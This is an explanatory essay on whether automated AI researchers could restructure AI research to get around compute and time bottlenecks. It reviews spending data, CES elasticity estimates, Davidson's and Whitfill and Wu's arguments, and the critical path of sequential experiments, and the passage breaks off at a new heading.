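# Whether automated researchers can reorganize AI research to remove its bottleneck steps

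## The steps of AI research and what can hold them up

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable by inventing methods, testing them, and training the models that companies release. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the developer Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An automated researcher would do an AI researcher's whole job, from proposing ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results.

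If automated researchers become plentiful, cognitive labor (the thinking, coding and analysis in research, whoever does it) will no longer be scarce, but computing power (compute) and time still will be. Training a large model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. The speedup in research would therefore depend on how many steps have to wait for computation, and on whether automated researchers could reorganize the work so that fewer do.

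### Training, loss and the compute multiplier

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the model some text, compares its prediction with what came next, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this many times with new text.

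Loss is the score that training is designed to lower. For each word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The loss is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, about 0.69 for one half, and zero for certainty. Researchers can compare two models by their average loss on text that the models have not seen. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, but loss is only a rough guide to capability.

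A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training and that training does not adjust. The standard example is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the loss can jump around or grow without limit.

Researchers often express the value of a new method as a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given result:

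compute multiplier = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

Suppose an old training method takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach a given loss and a new one takes 8 × 10²³, a compute multiplier of 1.25. A second improvement worth 1.2 would bring the total to 1.5 if the two do not interfere. Algorithmic progress consists of gains like these, which allow researchers to reach the same capability with less compute or greater capability with the same compute. A multiplier measured on a small model may not hold on a large one, and much of the expense of AI research comes from having to check whether it does.

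### One improvement, from idea to release

Suppose a researcher thinks she has a better optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights in response to each prediction error. Coming up with the idea took reading, some mathematics and a memory of what failed last year. Labor limits this step, which uses hardly any compute, and ten researchers can work on ideas in parallel. But good ideas often begin with an odd result in an earlier experiment, so the supply of experiments also matters a little.

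Labor limits the coding as well. She has to write the optimizer, make it run efficiently across many chips, and check that it does what she intended. AI began helping with this step early. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists writing code among the tasks AI systems already assist with, along with analyzing papers and generating training data.

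The next step is a small test. A new optimizer with a bad learning rate will lose to an old one with a good learning rate, so a fair comparison means trying several. Testing two optimizers with five learning rates and three small model sizes takes 30 runs, each of which may finish within hours. For a single idea, labor is still the main limit, since someone has to set up the runs, notice any that crash and decide whether a tiny gap in loss means anything. Abundant labor would be enough to make compute the limit instead, because researchers could test many more ideas, and a thousand ideas would take 30,000 runs.

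Some of the apparent shortage of chips in research comes from a shortage of researchers' attention. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that research tends to use chips less fully than final training runs do, because of waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. An automated researcher that restarted failed jobs overnight would recover some of that lost capacity without new chips.

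If the optimizer does well in small tests, it goes through larger ones. Developers often call the runs that prepare for a final training run "derisking runs". The biggest of these are near-frontier experiments, whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training runs. Compute limits how many of these tests a developer can run. A test that uses a tenth of the final run's compute costs about a tenth as much, so a developer can afford only a handful, and most ideas are never tested at this scale. Elapsed time also starts to matter, because each update to the model's weights starts from the result of the previous one, so extra chips shorten a run only up to a point.

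Researchers then combine the optimizer with other changes in a full training run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Both compute and elapsed time limit this step. Researchers help keep the run going and catch faults early, but a thousand more of them would have little to do once it has started. An optimizer that is ready a week late may have to wait for the next model.

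Evaluation comes last, and compute, labor and time can each limit it. Running a benchmark takes compute, while working out why a score changed takes labor. Testing whether the model can carry out a week-long task may take about a week, depending on how fast the model works. Because the final run included many changes at once, a good result is weak evidence that the optimizer helped. The best evidence for the optimizer's multiplier still comes from the larger tests before the final run, which compared runs with and without it, and a developer that skipped those tests would have trouble getting this evidence later.

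### Where the compute goes

These steps draw on a compute budget with three main parts. Developers use experiment compute to test ideas, final-training compute for the runs that directly produce released models, and inference compute to run finished models, mostly for customers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. According to Denain and Wu's figures, only 9.6% of the R&D spending, or roughly half a billion dollars, went to final training runs. Of the $6.8 billion total, about 26% went to inference, 7% to final training runs, and two thirds to other R&D compute.

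That last share is an upper bound on experiment compute, because it also covers synthetic data generation and models that OpenAI trained but never released. The total is also uncertain, since it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The documents gave $1 billion of research compute as a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI doubled this to $2 billion by assuming two years.

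Two smaller Chinese developers show a similar pattern. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the models the companies had published. Final runs came to an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Three companies are too few to show whether developers behind the frontier need fewer experiments, as one would expect since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips do more useful arithmetic per hour in a final run than in a messy series of experiments.

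Newer figures are less complete. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and roughly $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60% of the total. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists its reported cloud compute spending that year as $16.3 billion. If the projection held, OpenAI's R&D share fell from about 74% to about 55% in a year, as serving customers took up more of the chips. Budgets have kept growing since. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for the year.

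Automated researchers complicate the three-part division because they run on chips too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, accordingly puts a company's internal inference in its own category, separate from both R&D and service to customers. Anthropic, which has begun to publish a related number, estimated that AI-driven work took roughly 12% of its R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Past some point, adding another automated researcher takes computing capacity away from the experiments it was meant to design.

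The spending breakdown also shows that the most expensive part of research is not the part with the longest single wait. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget in 2024, but one of them may have lasted between three and nearly six months. Making experiments cheaper would save a lot of money without shortening that wait.

### What makes a step a bottleneck

A bottleneck step is one whose slowness limits the whole project, however fast the other steps become. Suppose a project takes twelve months, with six spent on labor and six on waiting for runs to finish. If labor becomes ten times as fast, it takes 0.6 months instead of six, so the project takes 6.6 months and goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast labor would only cut the project to six months, making it twice as fast. In general, if a fraction *w* of the time goes to waiting, the greatest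 possible speedup from labor is 1/*w*, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Economic models of research have a related limit when compute is fixed, and that limit depends on how well labor can substitute for compute.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the six months of waiting are fixed. If better-planned experiments cut the wait to two months, infinitely fast labor would make the project six times as fast, and with a one-month wait it would be twelve times as fast. Most of the disagreement about automated research is about how short the remaining wait can get.

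### Two views of the same process

On one view, the steps listed above result from scarce labor. Because researchers are few and expensive, developers have built a process that uses more computing to save researchers' time. It is often cheaper to launch a new run than to have a good researcher spend three weeks going through the logs of old ones. If labor were nearly free, the reverse would be true. Automated researchers could study every past run before asking for a new one, design each experiment to answer several questions, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Measurements of how long today's researchers wait would therefore reflect habits formed when labor was expensive.

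Eth and Davidson defend a milder version, in which the steps of AI research stay the same but get faster. They examine two obstacles to a rapid feedback loop in AI software. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of model could take months to train. They argue that both experiments and training runs could get progressively faster, because algorithmic improvements have made both more efficient in the past. This depends on developers using the efficiency gains to save time. A developer whose method becomes twice as efficient can run the same experiment in half the time, but could instead spend as long as before training a model that would previously have needed twice the compute, which would not shorten the wait.

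The opposing view holds that AI research cannot do without large experiments. No theory predicts in enough detail how a large neural network will respond to a new optimizer, and some problems appear only at large scale, so running the experiment provides information that more thinking cannot. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) states the underlying premise that researchers supply ideas and code but need compute to find out which ideas work. That premise alone shows only that research needs some compute. The stronger position adds that some experiments have to be large and that no number of smaller ones can replace them. If so, adding many automated researchers would mostly lengthen the queue for the same chips.

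Both sides can accept that compute limits the speed of research today. They disagree about whether researchers can get the information that large experiments provide without running them, and the answer may well depend on the kind of research.

Two ways to remove a bottleneck step are to replace it and to shrink it. Suppose a developer needs a large training run to test a new optimizer. A system that has studied thousands of past experiments could replace the run by predicting its result, and the developer would act on the prediction. This works to the extent that the predictions are right about ideas unlike those in the past experiments. The developer could instead shrink the step by making the run faster, or by testing the optimizer on a model a thousandth of the size and using a known rule to estimate the result at full size. The danger is that an optimizer may beat the alternatives on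 small models but do worse than them on the full-size model.

The third is to choose research that avoids the step. The developer sets the optimizer aside and assigns its automated researchers to directions where testing an idea takes little compute relative to labor. One such direction is improving the software around an existing model, which a researcher can test without training anything. How much this helps depends on how much progress those directions offer and how much progress the developer gives up by setting the optimizer aside.

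## Economic models of labor and compute in AI research

Economists have a formula for how much more a factory can produce if it hires far more workers but buys no new machines. People on both sides of the dispute over automated research have borrowed it, replacing machines with compute. The main unknown is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily cognitive labor can replace compute. Nobody has measured it well for AI research, and the values people defend imply anything from a maximum of twice today's pace to no limit.

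### The production function and its ceiling

The formula is the constant-elasticity production function, usually shortened to CES:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is cognitive labor and Y is the pace of progress in AI software. Each is measured as a multiple of its present level, so today K = L = Y = 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute at that starting point. If compute grows by 1% from there and labor stays the same, progress speeds up by about α%.

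The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is positive, σ is above 1 and labor and compute are substitutes, so enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and they are complements, so a shortage of compute limits progress no matter how much labor is added.

To find the ceiling, hold compute at 1 and let labor grow without limit. A growing number raised to a negative power shrinks toward zero, so the labor term disappears and only the compute term remains:

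Y → (α × 1^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1), or 2. An unlimited supply of brilliant automated researchers would double the pace of progress and do nothing more. The ceiling rises steeply as ρ approaches zero:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
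| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The last row is the Cobb–Douglas limiting case, where Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Ten times the labor speeds up progress by a factor of roughly two or three in every row, and the rows diverge only once labor is abundant, so a developer can't easily tell which row describes its research from a modest increase in labor.

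### An elasticity borrowed from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI used this formula to argue that limited compute would stop a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they looked to the rest of the economy, where complements are common. For example, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would keep AI progress below about six times its present pace. Progress would stop accelerating as it neared that limit, then slow down because ideas get harder to find.

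Tom Davidson quotes this argument and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports, secondhand, that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100. He doubts that any of these estimates carry over to AI research. In such studies, the ratio of labor to capital often varies by only a factor of two or so, while automation could multiply labor by thousands. The effect of a doubling reveals little about the ceiling. In the formula, doubling labor raises output by 38% at ρ = −0.4, where the ceiling is 5.7, and by 41% at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling.

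This is a good reason to distrust the factory number, but not to think the true number is higher. To support that claim, Davidson needs arguments specific to AI research.

### Davidson's reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck

One of Davidson's arguments is that AI research could be reorganized to suit abundant cognitive labor. Estimates of ρ over short periods tend to fall well below zero, while over the long run economies behave roughly as if ρ were 0. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. If a factory doubles its workforce overnight, the workers get in each other's way, but later the factory reorganizes around them. Davidson similarly expects that millions of automated researchers would at first be stuck waiting for the same chips, then find ways of working that make good use of the extra labor. He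 thinks fast AI systems could do this in days or weeks.

Historical evidence is a poor guide to how AI research would adapt to automation. Growing economies have accumulated more machines per worker, so their history mostly shows firms adapting to plentiful capital, whereas automated research would have to adapt to plentiful labor and a fixed stock of chips. It is also doubtful that research could adapt quickly. Automated researchers might learn to get more out of old experiment logs within days, but if a new method relies on experiments a thousandth of the usual size, they would have to check it against large runs before using it to build a model. Those runs require compute and take months.

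Davidson also gives an extreme example, which he credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of AI systems could simulate an experiment by labor alone, working through a neural network's arithmetic by thinking. Davidson grants that nobody could do this in practice. It would not help even in principle if the supply of chips were fixed, because automated researchers run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more computation to multiply two numbers by thinking about them than a chip uses to multiply them directly.

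A better argument is that smarter labor differs from more labor. Economists' estimates come from firms that hired more workers of the usual kind, whereas AI systems may become smarter and faster than any human researcher. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was a factor of six. If that is right, an improvement within the human range would be enough to exceed the ceiling of 5.7 that follows from the manufacturing estimate. The evidence is weak, however, because it consists of eight guesses about a hypothetical company.

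The effect of extra intelligence also depends on what researchers do with it. Researchers who extract twice as much information from every run have in effect doubled their compute, which doubles the ceiling. Producing more good ideas that all need the same tests only adds labor to the formula and leaves the ceiling unchanged.

Davidson next argues that compute matters only because researchers use it to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the labor, and a calculation that holds it fixed would be wrong. This argument works if researchers can keep learning from models of the same capability, but it fails if they need near-frontier experiments, because the efficiency gain applies to the frontier run as well. A developer that uses a tenth of its chips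 for a frontier run can fit ten such runs on its chips, both before and after the improvement.

Finally, Davidson objects that CES is a weakest-link formula, in which one stalled input holds back everything. He thinks AI research has several routes forward, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better ones, or improving the software around a finished model, and only one of them has to escape the compute bottleneck. This objection would succeed if any one route could go far enough alone, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a route could fall short. Suppose training involves two necessary processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, and further progress on that process can save at most another 0.5 units. Some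 routes also have a fixed limit. If the low-level programs that run on a chip already reach half its theoretical speed, perfect ones can only double it. Cunningham and colleagues expect progress of this kind to produce "growth spurts".

Davidson seems to be influenced most by his doubt that the ceiling on the speedup is low. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. After talking to AI researchers about what they would do with abundant labor, he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is an informed guess about the quantity in dispute, and he says that a sceptic could simply accept a low maximum. He adds that values within his range give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table already shows a clear difference at 1,000 times the labor, where research is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. Overall,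 he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone delivers a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Are labor and compute in balance today?

All the ceilings above assume α = 0.5, which means that slightly more labor would help about as much today as slightly more compute. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* objected that this would be an astonishing coincidence, given how much faster compute has grown than labor. The reader imagined a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, Bob. Someone there could apply the same formula, with ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than Bob, even though real AI companies already progress much faster than that.

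Davidson replied that Bob's company would know it was short of labor, since it would pay almost nothing for more chips. Real developers pay a great deal for both chips and top researchers, so neither input can be the sole bottleneck. This answers the Bob example but does not justify setting α to 0.5. A cost-minimizing developer divides its research budget according to how much each input adds at the margin, so α should be close to compute's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, guess that this share is between 59% and 75% at frontier developers. Setting α to two thirds is therefore a more careful assumption, and it supports the sceptics by cutting the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

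The same reader's historical argument supports the other side. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while labor grew by three or four. If the two inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ was −0.4, then once compute had outgrown labor ten-thousandfold, an extra 1% of compute would add only about 0.025% to the pace of progress. A sensible developer would then spend about 2.5% of its research budget on compute, but developers actually spend more than half.

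Davidson found this objection to the simple formula compelling, and moved further toward values of ρ above −0.2. But he thought the objection was weaker against a version that replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. A developer with total compute C, whose largest training run takes F, can run 100 × C/F experiments at 1% of the frontier size. Both C and F have grown enormously, so their ratio has changed far less than either. Near-frontier experiments could therefore still be scarce and complements to labor.

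The reader had a thought experiment that also counts against the near-frontier version. In it, a company has OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens who think ten times slower than people, and its best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median one. The company would be much slower than OpenAI, perhaps ten times slower. By symmetry, a staff who thought ten times faster than people and were all as good as OpenAI's best researcher should speed things up by about ten times. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

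However, the effects of losing and gaining labor are not symmetric in the formula. At ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, a tenth of the labor cuts progress to about a quarter of its present pace, while ten times the labor raises it only 2.4 times. A sceptic can therefore agree about the slow aliens and disagree about the fast ones, but must then believe that today's human research labor happens to be near the point where adding more starts to help much less.

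### Estimates from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the estimate from factories with one from AI research. They assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year.

Their method relies on the way firms respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' wages. A developer that can easily replace labor with compute should have responded by buying a great deal more compute per researcher, and a developer that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly have responded at all. If firms minimize costs, the CES formula gives

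ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope is the elasticity. When wages double relative to the price of compute, the ratio of compute to researchers should quadruple if σ is 2, and rise by only 41% if σ is 0.5. Whitfill and Wu gave each firm its own constant, to allow for lasting differences between them, and estimated σ at 2.58. That makes labor and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling.

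Then they counted experiments instead of raw compute. Their measure of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by the compute of the frontier training run, times a factor *x* for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is as informative as a full one, *x* is 1,000. The price of an experiment now rises with the size of the frontier run, and the equation gains a term:

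ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(frontier training compute) + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labor and experiments would be perfect complements, and more researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

The opposite results come from the same spending, with compute priced in different units. Over the decade, developers spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of an arithmetic operation fell over that time, so the growing share implies that firms were substituting compute for labor. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. By that measure, firms spent a growing share on compute even as it became more expensive,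 which implies that they found it hard to do without.

Whitfill and Wu point to one test between the two versions. If raw compute were the right measure, adding frontier training compute to the regression should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell sharply. This favors the frontier version, but their data make it a weak test. They had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1:3 in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the frontier equation and partly explains itself. The resulting estimate of σ depends on how headcount moved with prices for a given amount of training compute, and uses no data on how many experiments firms ran.

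The 1:3 ratio is also questionable, since Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending would make it nearer 9:1. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, only the constant would shift and σ would be unaffected, but a ratio that drifted over ten years could bias both estimates. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this risk is greatest for the frontier version, because a fixed ratio there assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run never changed.

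The other inputs are also rough. Headcounts include sales and operations staff. Reliable wage data come only from DeepMind's accounts and from OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, so Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, visa records and salary websites. They also had to guess which chips each firm was using. More fundamentally, the regression may treat compute purchases as substitution when companies would have made them even without cheaper chips, because they had discovered that larger models work better.

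Most of the paper's checks preserve the contrast between the estimates for raw compute and frontier experiments. The estimates for DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, are 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for frontier experiments. When Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled labor to isolate price changes that the firms had not caused themselves, they got 2.77 and 0.13. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so makes compute and labor complements. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, which understates the difference. With α = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.89 limits research to about 300 times today's pace. That limit is too high to matter for a long while, but the lower estimate shows that the finding of strong substitutes depends on how compute prices are calculated.

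The factor *x* may be the most useful part of the paper for the question of redesign. If *x* is constant, it has no effect on the paper's results. But if automated researchers could extrapolate from small runs better than people can, *x* would rise, and the same chips would supply more experiments that count as near-frontier. This could happen even if labor and compute were perfect complements.

### Fewer near-frontier experiments, continued progress

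Davidson uses recent history to argue against the claim that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck. He points out that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it did not.

According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and total chip capacity recently grew about 3.3 times a year. If both rates held, the number of possible training runs at any fixed fraction of frontier compute would fall by 18% to 34% a year.

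The decline may not have reached the companies that make most of the progress. A commenter on the LessWrong version observed that a developer whose models go from costing $1 million to costing $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each at 0.1% of the new size. That firm can run as many near-frontier experiments as before, even though the world as a whole can run fewer. Davidson replied that the biggest runs in 2015 would have used far less than 10% of OpenAI's compute, which he thought was no longer true, though he was not confident. On Epoch AI's figures, the R&D compute that OpenAI did not use for final runs in 2024 would have been enough for up to 900 experiments, each at 1% of the combined size of those runs.

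The research workforce also grew over the decade, and researchers got better at learning from small runs, so the number of effective experiments may have held steady while the raw number fell. That would reconcile the formula with the data, but it would also weaken the sceptics' case, since it means people have already been redesigning research around scarce large experiments. Another possibility would support the sceptics. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from training larger models, because some improvements help more at scale. That progress would slow down if compute stopped growing, however many automated researchers a company had.

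The history of the past decade is evidence against the idea that each unit of progress strictly requires a certain number of near-frontier experiments. It is much less informative about the case that matters for automation, where labor grows a thousandfold while the number of such experiments stays fixed, because nothing like that happened in that period.

### When faster research feeds on itself

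A ceiling limits how fast research can go, but whether an acceleration sustains itself also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is research effort from the CES formula. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work among parallel researchers. A φ below 1 means that each proportional improvement is harder than the last.

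When AI supplies the labor, better algorithms let more automated researchers run on the same chips. If labor and compute are substitutes, progress then becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think possible. If labor and compute are complements, fixed compute eventually caps F, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

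Limited compute can prevent an explosion even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill define the returns to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double. Progress accelerates on its own if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. They estimate returns of just under 1 from OpenAI's growth in staff and compute after 2022, while their central estimates from counts of published papers are above 1. All of these estimates assume that labor and compute grow together. If only labor grows, and compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, the returns fall to a third of their value, which puts every central estimate below 1. The top of Davidson's favored range for ρ is zero, which is equivalent to σ = 1, so on this calculation even that value would not be enough for an explosion.

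The newest model, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), divides research into many tasks, some that AI can do and some that only people can. AI progress lets AI take over more of the tasks and lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI already has. Tadepalli shows that a software-driven intelligence explosion needs both to happen fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the remaining human tasks would limit the pace of research, while taking over more tasks without those gains would spread a fixed amount of AI labor ever more thinly.

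He expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides growth in AI output per unit of compute (0.92 a year, in logarithms) by growth in research labor (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, he estimates how fast the human share of tasks is shrinking from the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and gets 3.45. Both conditions hold, but the efficiency condition barely does. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion followed in 49% of draws. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since the ranges come from noisy data that cover different periods.

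In Tadepalli's model, the elasticity σ, with a baseline of 0.61, measures how easily one research task can make up for another. It seems to have almost no bearing on whether an explosion occurs, accounting for about 2% of the uncertainty, while the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45%. The model includes the inference compute that runs the automated researchers but, as Tadepalli acknowledges, no experiment compute. His 49% probability of an explosion therefore assumes that experiments never hold research up. If experiments are a fixed input that labor cannot replace, the true probability is lower.

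Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more productive research becomes with each step in AI capability, without choosing a production function. On their rough numbers, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared in February 2025. This estimate relies on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which they consider very likely too high. They also think the gain per point is rising. If compute and labor are complements, it should eventually start to fall, because better AI researchers would be waiting for the same experiments.

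In a later paper, Whitfill, Wu and their coauthors call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and propose measuring the elasticity directly. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but less so with AI labor in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

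## Experiments that must wait for one another

The CES formula includes the amounts of labor and compute a developer has, but not the order in which the developer must use them. A developer with enough chips for a thousand experiments can still make slow progress if each experiment has to wait for the one before.

### The critical path

The critical path of a project is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. It sets the shortest time the project can take. On a building site, a carpenter can make the windows while others pour the foundation, but nobody can put on the roof before the walls are up.

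In AI research, the result of one experiment often decides what to try next. If a new optimizer makes the loss grow without limit, the researcher looks for the cause, and if it works, she tries it on a larger model. Some experiments need something that an earlier one produces. Researchers can't test a way of fine-tuning a model (training it a little further after it is finished) until the model exists. Separate teams can look for improvements at the same time if the improvements work independently, but some help only in combination. If a new mix of training data helps only with the new optimizer, a team that tests it with the old one will reject it.

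Suppose a research program consists of twelve experiments, each of which depends on the previous result. Each takes five days of labor, to interpret the last result and prepare the next run, and five days to run, so the program takes 120 days. Now suppose automated researchers do the labor thirty times faster. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this speed in its definition of full automation, which is replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The labor for each experiment then takes four hours instead of five days, and the program takes 62 days. Run time accounts for 60 of those days, so even infinitely fast labor would save only two more.

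The thirty copies do not speed up this program unless someone finds a way for them to work in parallel. In Forethought's formula, too, extra copies help less than extra speed. At its median settings, having thirty times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and making each of them thirty times faster multiplies that by 5.5, for about 15 in total. The same increase in speed makes the chain of twelve experiments only 1.9 times faster. The formula produces a larger gain because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for some of the waiting. That is more plausible for a company with hundreds of projects than for one line of research in which every step builds on the last.

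### Starting the next experiments before the current one ends

The extra copies become useful if they prepare for results before they arrive. Suppose each experiment has three possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. The developer can start all three next experiments during the current one, then keep the one that matches the outcome and discard the other two. Computer processors use the same method, called speculative execution, when they start work on instructions they may not need.

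Finishing two steps in the time of one this way takes four runs instead of two. Finishing three steps takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 runs instead of three. In general, with *b* possible successors at each point, finishing *d* steps in the time of one takes

1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1) runs.

For the twelve-experiment program, with enough automated researchers to prepare every run at once, the trade looks like this:

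| Steps finished at a time | Duration in days | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 31 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 52 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 |
| 12 | 5 | 265,720 |

A developer in a hurry might accept using twice the compute to finish in half the time. Going from 31 days to 16 requires another fivefold increase in compute, and running all the experiments at once is not feasible.

On fixed hardware, even the first step down the table may not save time. A developer might have four clusters of chips, each able to complete a run in five days. If a run could make perfect use of all four, it would finish in 1.25 days, and two runs in sequence would take 2.5 days. Speculating by starting four runs at once, one on each cluster, would take five days to reach the same point. But if a run cannot use more than one cluster, two runs in sequence take ten days, and speculation cuts the wait to five. So speculation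 saves time only when a single run cannot make good use of more chips, which in this example means that using all four clusters less than doubles its speed.

Training runs do reach that point, because the chips that share an update have to combine their results before the next update can begin, and with enough chips, exchanging data takes most of the time. Even then, the spare clusters must otherwise be idle, because every discarded run delays any other project waiting for them.

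Guessing which experiment will come next takes much less compute than starting every possible successor. If a researcher can pick the right successor 80% of the time, the developer can start only that one alongside the current run. Two steps then take an average of six days of running instead of ten, and use an average of 2.2 runs instead of two. Better predictions would therefore speed up research even at a company that still ran every experiment to check them. They would not help when a result leads to an idea that nobody had thought of, because nobody could have started that experiment early.

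### Stopping runs early

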